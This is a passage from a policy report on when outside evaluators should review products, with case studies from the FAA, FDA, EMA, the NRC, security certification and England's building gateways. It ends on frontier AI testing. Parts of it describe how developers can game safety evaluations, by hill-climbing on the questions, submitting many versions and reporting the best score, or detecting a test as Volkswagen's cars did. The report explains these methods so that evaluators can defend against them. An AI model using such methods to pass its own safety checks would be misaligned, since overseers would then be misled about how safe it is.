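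That request is typical of the pressure on a late reviewer. The company offers to restrict how the product is used, promises to fix it later, and points to similar products that are already flying. It doesn't ask the regulator to approve something plainly dangerous. These can be good reasons, and the FAA might have been right to agree. But the same arguments would carry little weight if the engineers were still choosing the design.

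Engine trouble, the pandemic, and cracks in a part that holds the engine, which stopped test flights in 2024, also delayed the 777X, so not all of the delay shows that the FAA has become a better reviewer. But the delays do suggest that when a regulator resists pressure at the end, projects will be held up more often unless evidence also starts arriving earlier.

### When the product moves on

The FAA's engineers had documents that described a version of MCAS that Boeing had already replaced. Computer security evaluators routinely faced the same problem, because software companies release new versions much faster than anyone can examine the old ones.

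In 1983 the US Department of Defense published its first standard for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. It graded products from D, for those that met no higher standard, up to A1, for those whose designers had argued mathematically that the design was secure. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, evaluated products itself, free of charge. Vendors still had to write the documents, answer the evaluators' questions and wait, often for years.

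Microsoft's Windows NT received its security ratings when the rated versions had already been replaced or were about to be. Microsoft released version 3.5 in September 1994, and it received a C2 rating, a fairly modest grade, in July 1995, after version 3.51 had come out. The rating also covered only computers that were not connected to a network, which was not how most customers used the product. Version 4.0 came out in 1996 and got its C2 rating at the end of 1999, a few weeks before Windows 2000 went on sale.

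A government office that wanted a rated system could therefore buy the old version, or buy the new one and assume that the rating was still useful. Attackers also keep finding new flaws, and fixing them changes the software. A customer who stayed with the certified version might be left with a flaw, while one who installed the fix might no longer have the product that the evaluators had examined.

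The Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced the Orange Book and its European counterparts from the late 1990s, moved evaluation to commercial laboratories paid by the vendor. It has seven levels of assurance, and the higher ones require more design documents and testing. More laboratories meant shorter queues, but preparing the evidence still took a long time. An evaluation at the middle levels could take several months to two years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vendors in the 1990s reported spending $1 million to $2.5 million on evaluations of comparable depth. Windows 2000 received its certificate in October 2002, a year after Microsoft released its successor, Windows XP.

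Vendors caused some of the delay. Many treated the certificate as a condition of selling to governments and started assembling the documents after the product was finished, much like the railway teams that rush to complete a safety case for the assessor. An evaluator who reads those documents may find a weakness, but by then the programmers are working on the next version, which the finding may improve if someone passes it on.

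Schemes have tried two main remedies. Under the Orange Book, the government trained a vendor's own staff to check each new version and keep its rating up to date. This was much faster, but it gave the vendor's employees the same double role as Boeing's authorised staff. Under the Common Criteria, the American scheme later moved from the general levels towards a short, fixed list of requirements and tests for each type of product, such as a firewall or a mobile phone. Vendors know the list in advance and can build to it, and the laboratory has less to examine, so the evaluation ends sooner. However, the laboratory may overlook a weakness that the list does not cover.

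## Do products discussed early with regulators get approved faster, and are they as safe?

The best measurements of the effects of early review come from medicines. Regulators judge dozens of new drugs a year under broadly similar rules, so researchers can compare hundreds of products. The most careful study, of an American programme for promising drugs, estimated that intensive early guidance shortened development by 23%. It found no rise in reported side effects, but the safety data were too limited to rule out a large increase.

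### How drug companies consult regulators

A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dosage, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it on more people. Approval usually rests on the Phase III trials, which typically last one to four years each. If the company measures the wrong outcome, it may have to run another trial, so the best time to ask the regulator which outcome to measure is before Phase III begins.

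In the United States, companies can meet the FDA at the end of Phase II to discuss their plans. They can also request a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA reviews the detailed plan for a main trial within 45 days. After a written agreement, the FDA will normally change its position only if a substantial scientific issue emerges after the trial begins. The agreement covers the trial's design, so approval still depends on the results.

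The European Medicines Agency (EMA) offers companies "scientific advice" at any stage of development. *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (Regnström, 2017) describes a working party of up to 36 experts who answer within 40 to 70 days. They comment on the company's plans and do not assess its data in advance. The advice is not legally binding, but the committee that approves the advice also judges the eventual application, and the advice reflects the standards the committee will apply.

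### Why half of new American drugs failed at first

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) covers 302 new drugs that companies first submitted to the FDA between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 (50%) at the first attempt and had approved 222 (73.5%) by June 2013. For the 71 drugs approved only after resubmission, the median delay was 435 days from the first rejection.

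Some of the 151 first-time failures were bad drugs. In 11 cases, more patients died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of these drugs during the study. Another 20 drugs beat a placebo but seemed less effective than existing treatments. Earlier talks could not have made these drugs better, though they might have persuaded some companies to stop sooner.

Other failures came from the way companies had designed their trials:

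- In 24 cases the FDA could not tell what dose patients should take. Companies often choose a dose early and seldom compare several in Phase III.
- In 20 cases the trial measured an unsuitable outcome. Some companies measured it too early to see the full effect. Others showed a change in a laboratory value, such as uric acid, without evidence that a change of that size helped patients.
- In 11 cases the people in the trials did not resemble the people likely to take the drug.

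A reviewer could have raised any of these problems after reading the trial plan. Together they affected at most 55 of the 151 failures (36%), since some drugs may have had more than one problem. Sacks and colleagues concluded that early and frequent dialogue could reduce delays. However, they did not compare companies that had consulted the FDA with those that hadn't, and some failed applicants may have received advice and ignored it.

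Ignoring regulators' advice does seem to delay approval. FDA staff analysed 103 letters from 2008 to 2017 in which the agency refused to begin a full review because the application was incomplete. According to Citeline's *FDA Refuse-To-File Decisions Are Rare*, disregarded advice was often among the reasons, and a refusal could delay a drug's approval by a year and a half.

More recent rejections look different at first sight. Of 202 rejection letters that the FDA sent between 2020 and 2024 and has since published, 150 raised problems with quality or manufacturing, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025). Advice on trial design would not have prevented those problems, although earlier attention to manufacturing might have.

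But this first batch covered only drugs that the FDA later approved, so it leaves out companies that never fixed their problems. In the older data, 76% of the drugs that were never approved had failed to show that they worked well enough, compared with 39% of those approved late. The first batch therefore probably underrepresents weak trials. The FDA later released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, which it said detailed deficiencies in safety and effectiveness.

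Rejection is still common. In an analysis by the consultancy Avalere Health, cited by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, 37% of drugs and biological products received a rejection letter in the 2018–2022 funding cycle. The older study's rate was higher, at 50%, but it left out biological products, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

### Did following European advice help?

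The most quoted European figures come from *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer, Jakobsson and Zafiropoulos, 2015). The paper covers applications submitted between 2008 and 2012 and examines whether each company had followed the EMA's advice on the trial's main outcome, comparison treatment and statistical methods. Of the applications that followed the advice, 85% succeeded, against 41% of "the others".

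The 41% comes from 29 applicants that did not follow the EMA's advice to change a trial design it had judged unacceptable, not from companies that never asked for advice.

| The EMA's view of the planned trial | What the company did | Applications | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Kept to the plan | 38 | 32 (84%) |
| Unacceptable | Changed the plan as advised | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| Unacceptable | Did not make the advised changes | 29 | 12 (41%) |
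| Acceptable | Changed the agreed main outcome | 1 | 1 |

The 85% combines the first two rows, so it includes 38 companies whose plans were already acceptable. The second row is better evidence that early advice helps. Its 50 companies changed an unacceptable design and then did as well as the companies that had started with an acceptable one, and far better than the 29 that kept their designs.

Even so, the companies that changed their plans may have differed in other ways. Larger trials and tougher comparisons cost money, and Regnström notes that large companies ask for advice and follow it more often. In applications decided between 2004 and 2007, company size and compliance with advice each predicted success after accounting for the other. A company that doubts its drug will beat the standard treatment also has a reason to avoid the comparison the EMA wants, and its application might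 have failed under either design.

The outcome also depends on the committee that approved the advice. If the committee applies its standards consistently, companies that reject them will fail more often, whether or not the standards are good. The figures are therefore better evidence that the EMA's advice predicts its decisions than that the advice improves medicines.

Asking for advice made little difference by itself. In Hofer and colleagues' data, 106 of the 143 applications that had received relevant advice succeeded (74%), as did 62 of the 89 without it (70%). Garsen, Steenhof and Zwiers (2021), in *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, also found almost no gap among 96 European applications for cancer drugs between 2010 and 2019. Of these, 69 of the 78 with advice succeeded, as did 16 of the 18 without it. Advice didn't shorten the EMA's review. But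 most of the drugs without advice belonged to a class that regulators already knew, so their makers may have had less to ask. The two applications that failed without advice both came from small companies.

The timing of the request mattered too. Among companies that asked for advice before their main trials, 70 of 90 followed it, compared with 18 of 28 among those that asked during the trials. Of the companies that did not follow the advice, 11 of the 20 that asked early succeeded, compared with only two of the 10 that asked late. These numbers are small, but they fit the explanation that a company cannot easily change a trial once patients have enrolled.

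Applications that followed the advice also went through the EMA faster, taking 367 days on average, including the time companies spent answering questions, compared with 428 days for those that didn't. They drew about five major objections each, while the others drew nearly ten.

Poor trial design is still a leading reason for failure in Europe. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) covers 47 applications that failed between 2021 and 2025. Reviewers had criticised the study design in 36 of them, for example because the company had tested its drug without a control group when a randomised trial was feasible. One refused drug, the Alzheimer's treatment Aduhelm, had been in PRIME, the EMA's programme of enhanced early dialogue. This study and the one on cancer drugs both come from a consultancy that advises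 companies on their applications and so has an interest in recommending preparation.

### The breakthrough therapy programme

Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation in 2012 for drugs that treat serious conditions. To qualify, a company needs early clinical evidence that its drug is substantially better than existing treatments. The FDA then gives the company intensive guidance on the whole development programme, including which outcomes to measure, which patients to enrol and whether the trial needs a control group. Senior FDA managers take part, whereas companies without the designation usually deal with the review staff.

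More than half of the designated drugs treat cancer, and nearly all also qualified for a faster review, so simply comparing drugs with and without the designation would be misleading. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for similar drugs from before 2012 that would probably have received the designation if it had existed.

The researchers started with 396 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2018, of which 60 had the breakthrough designation. A matching program paired those 60 with 23 earlier drugs, and 167 ordinary drugs with 109 earlier ones. It matched them on type of molecule, disease area, other fast-track programmes, serious safety warnings and whether the company was publicly listed. This produced four groups, with breakthrough-type and ordinary drugs each split into before and after 2012.

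The researchers then compared the two changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose development time rose by 10% for ordinary drugs and fell by 10% for breakthrough-type drugs. Without the programme, the breakthrough-type drugs would presumably also have taken 10% longer. They took 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82 times as long as expected, so the estimated effect is an 18% reduction. The method works only if both kinds of drug would otherwise have followed the same trend.

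In the actual data, the estimated coefficient for the time from the start of Phase III to the application was −0.258. Because the model uses logarithms, this means a 23% reduction (e^(−0.258) ≈ 0.77). The estimate was almost the same when time was measured from the start of Phase II. In an alternative calculation, the reduction was about 356 days from the start of Phase III and 532 days from the start of Phase II.

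Because so few drugs were designated, the true effect could be quite different from the estimates. The standard errors in the working paper give a 95% range of 4% to 38% shorter for the time from Phase II. For Phase III, the range is 42% shorter to 2% longer, so that estimate on its own doesn't quite rule out no effect.

The designation did not clearly change how long the FDA took to review the finished application. Companies saved the time earlier, while planning and running their trials. Chandra and colleagues had expected this and treated it as a check on their method.

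Stern (2024) reported a larger effect of 30%. The study covered drugs approved between 2006 and 2020 and measured the time from the end-of-Phase-II meeting to approval. FDA experts, rather than a matching program, chose the comparison drugs. This estimate and the 23% estimate are well within each other's margin of error, but they are not fully independent because Stern co-wrote both studies, which probably include many of the same drugs.

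### Were the drugs as safe?

Chandra and colleagues measured safety by counting the side effects that patients, doctors and companies reported to the FDA in the first two to six months after approval. They divided this count by the number of prescriptions in a large insurance database, because a popular drug will have more reports even if it is no more dangerous. Designated drugs had significantly more reports in total, but no statistically detectable increase in reports per prescription.

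The rates are very uncertain. Six months after approval, the estimated rate for designated drugs was about 7% lower than expected, but the 95% range runs from about 70% lower to almost three times as high. At three and four months, the estimate was more than double the expected rate, but the range again included no change. The working paper states that the data rule out an increase of more than 20% a month, but its standard errors are far too large to support that.

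Doctors and patients also don't report every side effect, and six months is too short to detect harms that develop slowly. The prescription counts came only from pharmacy claims, which can miss drugs given by infusion in hospitals and clinics, including many cancer treatments.

### What besides early advice could explain the speed?

Chandra and colleagues found that designated drugs went through simpler Phase III trials. The trials were no smaller, but they were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random and 45 points less likely to be double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. Early advice may have helped companies avoid unnecessary complexity. For example, if a cancer almost never shrinks without treatment, a trial without a control group can still show that a drug works.

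But randomisation and blinding also protect against bias, so part of the time saved may have come from accepting weaker evidence about how well the drugs work. The FDA applies the same approval standard with or without the designation, and says its flexibility on trial design depends on the disease. The study did not test whether doctors later prescribed the drugs less appropriately.

The selection of drugs may also explain some of the effect. The FDA grants the designation because of impressive early results, which the matching program did not use. A drug that shrinks most patients' tumours can be proven effective sooner than one with a modest effect, however often its maker meets the regulator. The experts who chose the comparison drugs for the 30% estimate could have taken this into account, but they chose with hindsight.

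Another possibility is that senior managers' attention settled disputes faster, whatever advice they gave. The designation also lets companies submit parts of an application before the rest is ready. A company may find it easier to raise money and recruit patients once it can advertise a "breakthrough", although the study did not measure this.

Chandra and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at Fast Track, an older programme that offers nearly the same benefits but without the intensive guidance and senior managers' commitment. Development times for Fast Track drugs did not fall after 2012, so a general improvement in drugs for serious diseases is a less likely explanation. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the managers' attention, because the breakthrough programme introduced both together.

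If guidance is what speeds approval, inexperienced companies should gain most, since they know least about what the FDA will accept. Measured from the start of Phase III, companies in the study with fewer previous approvals saved about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But measured from the start of Phase II, the experienced companies saved more, 37% against 25%. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty, so it is plausible but not well established that inexperienced companies benefit most.

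Two further limits apply to the whole study. Every drug in it was approved, so it cannot show whether guidance raises a drug's chance of approval. The FDA rejects some applications with the designation, and Pink Sheet's *When Breakthrough Falls Short* reported that it had issued more than half of all its rejection letters for such drugs since 2020. The FDA also received no extra money for the programme, so the senior staff who advised these companies had less time for other work, such as generic drugs and manufacturing.

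### Two reactor applications

Nuclear regulators review too few new designs to produce this kind of statistics, but two American applications show how differently early talks can turn out. Oklo, a start-up, wanted to build and operate a reactor in Idaho that would produce about 1.5 megawatts of electricity. TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming using its Natrium design. British regulators are also assessing that design.

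Both companies talked to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for about three years before they applied. Oklo began in 2016 and applied in March 2020. The NRC accepted the application for review that June but planned to settle several basic questions first, including what the worst credible accident would be and which parts of the plant counted as safety equipment. In January 2022 it denied the application because Oklo still had not supplied enough information on accidents and the classification of its safety equipment, but Oklo was free to apply again.

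TerraPower used its early talks to deal with some of these questions. It sent the NRC separate reports on topics such as its design criteria and fuel testing, which staff could review before the main application arrived in March 2024. The NRC accepted the application in May 2024, finished its safety evaluation in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and authorised construction in early 2026.

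The comparison suggests that what a company and its regulator settle matters more than how long they talk, but the cases differ in too many other ways to prove it. TerraPower had far more money, including federal support, and its design drew on sodium-cooled reactors that had already run in the United States. It applied only for permission to build, which requires a preliminary design, and still needs a licence to operate, whereas Oklo applied for both at once. The politics had also changed by 2025, when the president ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

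Oklo returned to the NRC with a different approach. In 2025, before Oklo formally submitted a new application, the agency's staff checked part of the draft for missing information and found no significant gaps in that part.

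## What can go wrong when evaluators are involved early?

An evaluator who has advised a company for a year may find it hard to reject the product at the end. Regulators in several industries accept this risk because early advice is useful, and they try to limit it with rules. Builders may also learn what the tests contain, the product may change after the evaluator has examined it, and early reviews add expense and delay.

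### How the FDA worked with Biogen on Aduhelm

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm, after an independent committee concluded from the data that the trials would probably fail. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021. Congressional staff spent 18 months investigating what happened in between and published their findings in the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

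Two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research discussed the results at a conference with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, where Biogen and the FDA agreed in June 2019 to analyse the data together. The data were incomplete and partly contradictory, with only one of the two trials seeming to show a benefit.

Over the next year, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, including more than 40 meetings of a joint working group. The exact number is unknown because the FDA did not keep a full record. Biogen wrote up the working group's meetings and emailed the notes to the agency. FDA files listed only 13 meetings with the company, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA’s fast-track drug approvals*.

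The FDA's statisticians doubted the results. In September 2019 one of them told colleagues that the trials did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, the working group stopped inviting the statisticians to its meetings, so it lost the people most likely to object.

Before deciding on a difficult drug, the FDA often consults a committee of outside experts. It usually sends them its own analysis separately from the company's. For Aduhelm, the FDA and Biogen wrote a single document together, which only the agency's cancer office had done before, nine times. In October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's part of the document. An expert would have taken that paragraph for Biogen's argument, and the FDA's comments on it for an independent reply. The FDA's statisticians had two or three days to comment on the draft.

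None of the 11 outside experts recommended approving Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, when they met in November 2020. The following April, a council of senior FDA staff also responded unfavourably to the case for ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider the drug for accelerated approval, which requires only an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aduhelm reduced amyloid plaques, which are brain deposits associated with Alzheimer's disease. The FDA had never asked the outside experts about this route, and three of them resigned after the approval. Medicare, the public insurer that covers most Alzheimer's patients in the United States, later agreed to pay for the drug only in approved studies. Biogen withdrew it in January 2024, according to MedPath's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen,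 Sarepta Drugs*.

An internal FDA review, completed a week before the approval, found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen's application had been inappropriate. Patients had no drug that slowed the disease, and Dunn thought that one of the trials might be "a home run". The reviewers concluded that FDA policy supports working closely with the company in such cases. But they conceded that the amount of collaboration was unusual and that the agency should not have used a joint document while its own staff disagreed. The FDA responded to the congressional findings by saying that it has to talk to companies often to get the information it needs (Roll Call, *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug*).

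The congressional investigators objected that the FDA had committed itself to the collaboration before anyone had done the analyses that might justify it. That criticism is fair, but the contacts may not have caused the approval. The FDA might have approved the drug anyway because patients had so few alternatives. European regulators also advised Biogen early, through PRIME, and still refused to approve it.

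Aduhelm may also be unusual. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 24 drugs that received accelerated approval. The inspector general had concerns about three, including Aduhelm. In all three cases the FDA had overridden doubts from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. The investigation did not uncover malfeasance or systemic problems, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025). The inspector general looked at how the FDA handled changes to analysis plans, internal disputes and records of meetings (AJMC, 2025), so the findings don't show whether companies that had more contact with the FDA got more doubtful approvals. The evidence that close contact between evaluators and companies leads to bad decisions is therefore mostly one very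 well-documented case.

### Judging one's own advice

Even an honest evaluator can be a poor judge of their own advice. Suppose the infusion-pump company asks its evaluator how to rank the alarms, and follows the evaluator's suggestion that the blocked-line alarm should silence all the others. At the final review, the same evaluator triggers several alarms at once, hears the blocked-line alarm and is satisfied. A reviewer who had not given the advice might ask what happens if the battery runs out while the low-battery warning is silent.

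The problem gets worse when the developer also pays evaluators for other work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of American public companies from providing those companies with certain other services, including designing their accounting systems.

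Certifiers face a similar restriction. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, they may not design a product they certify or offer the client consultancy on it. They may still explain their findings and clarify what a requirement means. A certifier can therefore tell the pump company that its tests do not cover simultaneous alarms, but the company has to work out the ranking itself.

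England's Building Safety Regulator sets a similar limit. Its *Building control timeline* says that the regulator cannot advise applicants on design or structure and that they should ask their architect or engineer. The drawback is that a builder may spend weeks looking for a solution that the inspector could have described in a minute.

A ban on consulting doesn't help if the certifier depends on the builder for business, because a lenient certifier can win customers without giving them advice. Before a fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people in London in 2017, developers in England could choose between private building inspectors and the local council. The public inquiry found that competition for work had created a conflict of interest in council departments as well as private firms, according to a summary by the law firm Beale & Co. The Building Control Independent Panel, which the government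 asked to consider removing commercial interest from the system, also found conflicts of interest there. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA on the 737 MAX faced a related conflict, and so do AI evaluators who need a company's permission to test its models.

### Builders who learn the test

For years, regulators measured exhaust emissions by putting a car on rollers and running it through a fixed sequence of speeds that carmakers knew. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect this sequence and reduce emissions during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test.

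Builders can also make a test unreliable without meaning to cheat. When AI developers use evaluations to guide their work, which Weidinger and colleagues call "hill-climbing", they end up with a model that suits those particular questions. The same questions then can't show that the model is safe.

Keeping the questions secret helps, but the developer still learns something from each result. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 10% of all prompts of a certain kind, and an evaluator tests it on 100 secret prompts. The developer submits 20 versions, all with the same 10% rate. If chance affects each version's result independently, the best of the 20 will fail about five times on average. The developer can then release that version and report a failure rate of about 5%, though the true rate is still 10%.

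An evaluator can avoid this by limiting how many versions the developer may submit and using new prompts for the final judgement. It can also report less detailed results during development, such as a broad range instead of an exact score.

Google DeepMind uses a version of this approach in its assurance evaluations of Gemini models. The evaluators keep their prompts secret and pass on only high-level findings. An evaluator might report that a model gives unsafe advice about medicines more often when the user claims to be a nurse. The developers then write their own prompts on that theme and use them to retrain the model. If the model also improves on the evaluators' hidden prompts, it has probably learned something general.

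General findings are harder to act on than exact examples. Developers may be unable to reproduce a rare failure from a one-line description, or may fix a slightly different problem.

Secrecy matters less when the test covers everything the product must do. If the pump company knows that the evaluator will trigger every combination of alarms, it can design the pump to pass, and the pump will be safer. A test of an AI model can include only a tiny sample of what users might type, so the developer shouldn't know the sample in advance.

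### Findings that go out of date

Evaluators who examine an AI model before its release typically test development checkpoints, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The developer may then train the model further or add filters. An early evaluator can therefore warn about a fault that the developer was about to remove, or approve a model that later becomes dangerous.

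The chance that an early finding is out of date grows quickly as the builders change the system. Suppose they make ten changes after an evaluation, and each has an independent 5% chance of overturning the evaluation's main conclusion. The probability that the conclusion survives all ten changes is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Even if the evaluator was right at the time, there is about a 40% chance that the finding no longer holds for the finished product.

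Some harms are also hard to measure before people use the product. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish what an AI system can do from how people respond to it and what it does to society. Researchers can test early whether a model makes false statements, but whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who is using the model and whether the product warns them. Effects on public trust depend on even more factors. Researchers don't have to run the three kinds of test in sequence, and they can study volunteers using an unreleased model, but volunteers may not behave as millions of customers do.

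Early findings can be useful without being exact. If a checkpoint gives dangerous answers to 30% of a set of prompts, the developers know they have work to do, whether the final rate would have been 5% or 15%. But it would be a mistake to report that 30%, or an early result of 1%, as the failure rate of the released model.

Evaluators can also begin with questions whose answers don't depend on the final details, such as whether a test plan covers simultaneous alarms or whether a tower has enough staircases. Failure rates do depend on those details, so evaluators should measure them again at the end. In between, someone has to check whether each change affects earlier conclusions. The Building Safety Regulator told Parliament in 2025 that designs will inevitably change during construction, and that the law in England requires builders to assess every change properly. Without such a duty, a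 final reviewer may rely on an old description, as the FAA did with MCAS.

### England's building gateways

The British government responded to the Grenfell Tower fire by introducing three checkpoints, called gateways, for tall residential buildings in England. At gateway 1, fire-safety specialists comment on the planning application. At gateway 2, the Building Safety Regulator must approve the design before construction starts. This rule has applied since October 2023 to new blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, and it also covers most building work on existing tall blocks. The old rules, which still cover lower buildings, allowed work to begin while inspectors were reading the plans. At gateway 3, the regulator checks the finished building before anyone moves in.

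*The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* (2023) give the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. In the 12 weeks to August 2025, the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks and the regulator approved only 39% of applications, according to Roofing Today's *Gateway 2 Approvals Gain Momentum* (2026).

The most recent figures, from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026), cover the 12 weeks to November 1, 2026.

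| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time | Applications approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 40 of 42 |
| External repairs, such as replacing dangerous cladding | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 113 of 122 |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 199 of 218 |

Decisions on new buildings now take less than half as long as in 2025 but still exceed the legal limit by eight weeks. Decisions on work to existing buildings take about four times the limit. The regulator had 1,116 internal refurbishment cases open in November and had decided 218 in the previous 12 weeks. At that pace it would need more than a year to clear them, even if no new ones arrived, although some may turn out to be invalid. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) reports 1,687 open gateway 2 applications of all types.

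The regulator caused much of the early delay. It relied on inspectors, fire specialists and engineers from other organisations, and took five or six weeks to assemble a team for each case. It had also underestimated how many applications it would receive. In August 2025 it set up a unit for new buildings with its own inspectors and engineers. It planned to let builders start on foundations while it reviewed the rest of the design, and it more often approved designs before receiving some of the less critical details.

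Applicants caused delays too. By 2025 the regulator had rejected 40% of gateway 2 applications at the first check, often because they lacked basic information that the law requires. The regulator says well-prepared applications go through about 50% faster. Builders probably send better applications now than in 2023, but the approval rate may also have risen because the regulator has become more willing to accept unfinished details. The published figures don't separate these two explanations.

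Some of the extra time before construction replaces work that builders used to do later. Judith Hackitt, who led the official review that recommended the gateways, wanted builders to plan in more detail before they started. A design costs about the same whether an architect completes it in January or July. But waiting in a queue for 20 weeks adds nothing to the design, and the builder may be paying interest on the land. In the simple cost model, that wait is part of r, the cost of the review, so an inspection that takes a few days can be more expensive than the mistakes it prevents.

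Delay can also be dangerous. In December 2025 a House of Lords committee called the regulator's delays "unacceptable" because they left residents waiting longer for dangerous cladding to be replaced and raised costs for flat owners in those buildings, according to the Fire Industry Association's *Building Safety Regulator Delays “unacceptable” Asserts House of Lords Committee* (2025). Although a review that delays a new block keeps people out of a building that may be unsafe, delaying a repair leaves residents in a building that probably is unsafe.

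The benefits are less clear. No new building that passed gateway 2 had reached its final assessment by November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether early approval reduces the number of faults found at the end. At gateway 1, which has a longer record, fire-safety specialists objected to 57% of planning applications in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. The regulator attributes the fall partly to builders thinking about fire safety earlier. But new guidance in those years also told builders to put at least two staircases in tall blocks, and single staircases had caused most of the early objections.

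Gateway 1 is cheaper to run partly because the specialists only advise, and the local planning authority decides how much weight to give their advice. This also separates the people who advise from the people who decide.

### Exposing secrets

The risk of leaks is another reason for companies to keep evaluators out until the end. An outsider who works on a project for a year sees much more of it, and has more chances to leak something, than one who spends two weeks with the finished product. An AI company's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying for the training and can remove its safety measures.

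Hurel and colleagues identified the dangers by consulting 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and outside evaluators. Their list includes theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They also describe three levels of access:

- With black-box access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers.
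- With grey-box access, the evaluator also gets some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and may be able to train the model further.
- With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the weights, the training data and the developer's own records.

Each higher level of access allows better tests but creates more risk. An evaluator with only black-box access may see a model refuse a dangerous request but not know why it refused or how easily someone could undo the refusal. Hurel and colleagues' severity ratings for each danger are expert judgements, not counts of past incidents. Google funded the work, and AI companies have an interest in stressing the risks of outside access, but the researchers also argue that evaluators need more access than they usually get.

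Companies can reduce the risk without excluding evaluators. They can give each person only the access their test needs, end that access on a fixed date, and have the evaluator work on the company's own computers. But running tests there may reveal secret test questions to the company. The company can agree not to record or read the prompts, but the evaluator then has to trust the company or find a technical way to check.

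### Safeguards and their costs

The FDA had some of the usual protections when it reviewed Aduhelm, including outside experts who had not worked with Biogen and who gave a clear answer. But the FDA was free to ignore them, and it did not consult them again when it switched to accelerated approval. Reviewers who haven't worked with a company offer little protection if the people who have can change the basis for approval afterwards.

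The health department's inspector general recommended that the FDA define which drugs its accelerated approval council must consider. The FDA disagreed and had not carried out the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026. The FDA did carry out a second recommendation, to keep better records of meetings with companies. Good records would have shown sooner how closely the agency was working with Biogen, but they would not have brought the statisticians back into the discussions.

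Written advice protects both sides, because the company can show what the evaluator told it and a later reviewer can see the reasons for it. But written advice is also harder to abandon if it was wrong. In Pre-Submissions, the FDA can depart from its earlier advice when important new issues arise, which is a reasonable compromise.

Rotating evaluators counters loyalties that build up slowly. US law, for example, requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over the role after five years. But in a field with few specialists, such as reactor control systems or frontier AI, there may be nobody equally qualified to take over.

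| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Different people advise and decide | Evaluators approving their own suggestions | More staff, and decisions that may contradict the advice |
| Staff log every contact with the company | Hidden influence, and disputes about who agreed to what | Time spent on records, and less frank discussion |
| Evaluators give advice in writing | Private promises and unexplained changes of position | Slower and more cautious advice |
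| Someone new checks the evidence at the end | Blind spots that builders and early reviewers share | Repeated work, and late objections to settled decisions |
| Evaluators rotate after a fixed period | Loyalty to a company that grows over years | Lost knowledge, which the builders must help replace |

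## How much time do outside evaluators get with new AI models before release?

Outside evaluators usually get between three working days and three weeks with a new frontier AI model before its release. The developer decides how long they get. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but few evaluators are known to have had that long.

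Only a few outside organisations test AI models before release. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much a model can do without human help. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, and SecureBio tests whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models. Most of the published testing periods are for models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

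### The windows on record

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they publish with each new model. Some cards state how long outside evaluators had to test the model, but many don't. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the figures available up to April 2026, with quotations from the system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen found the figures with the help of an AI model and checked only some of them, so some entries may be wrong. The last column of the table converts each testing period into weekdays.

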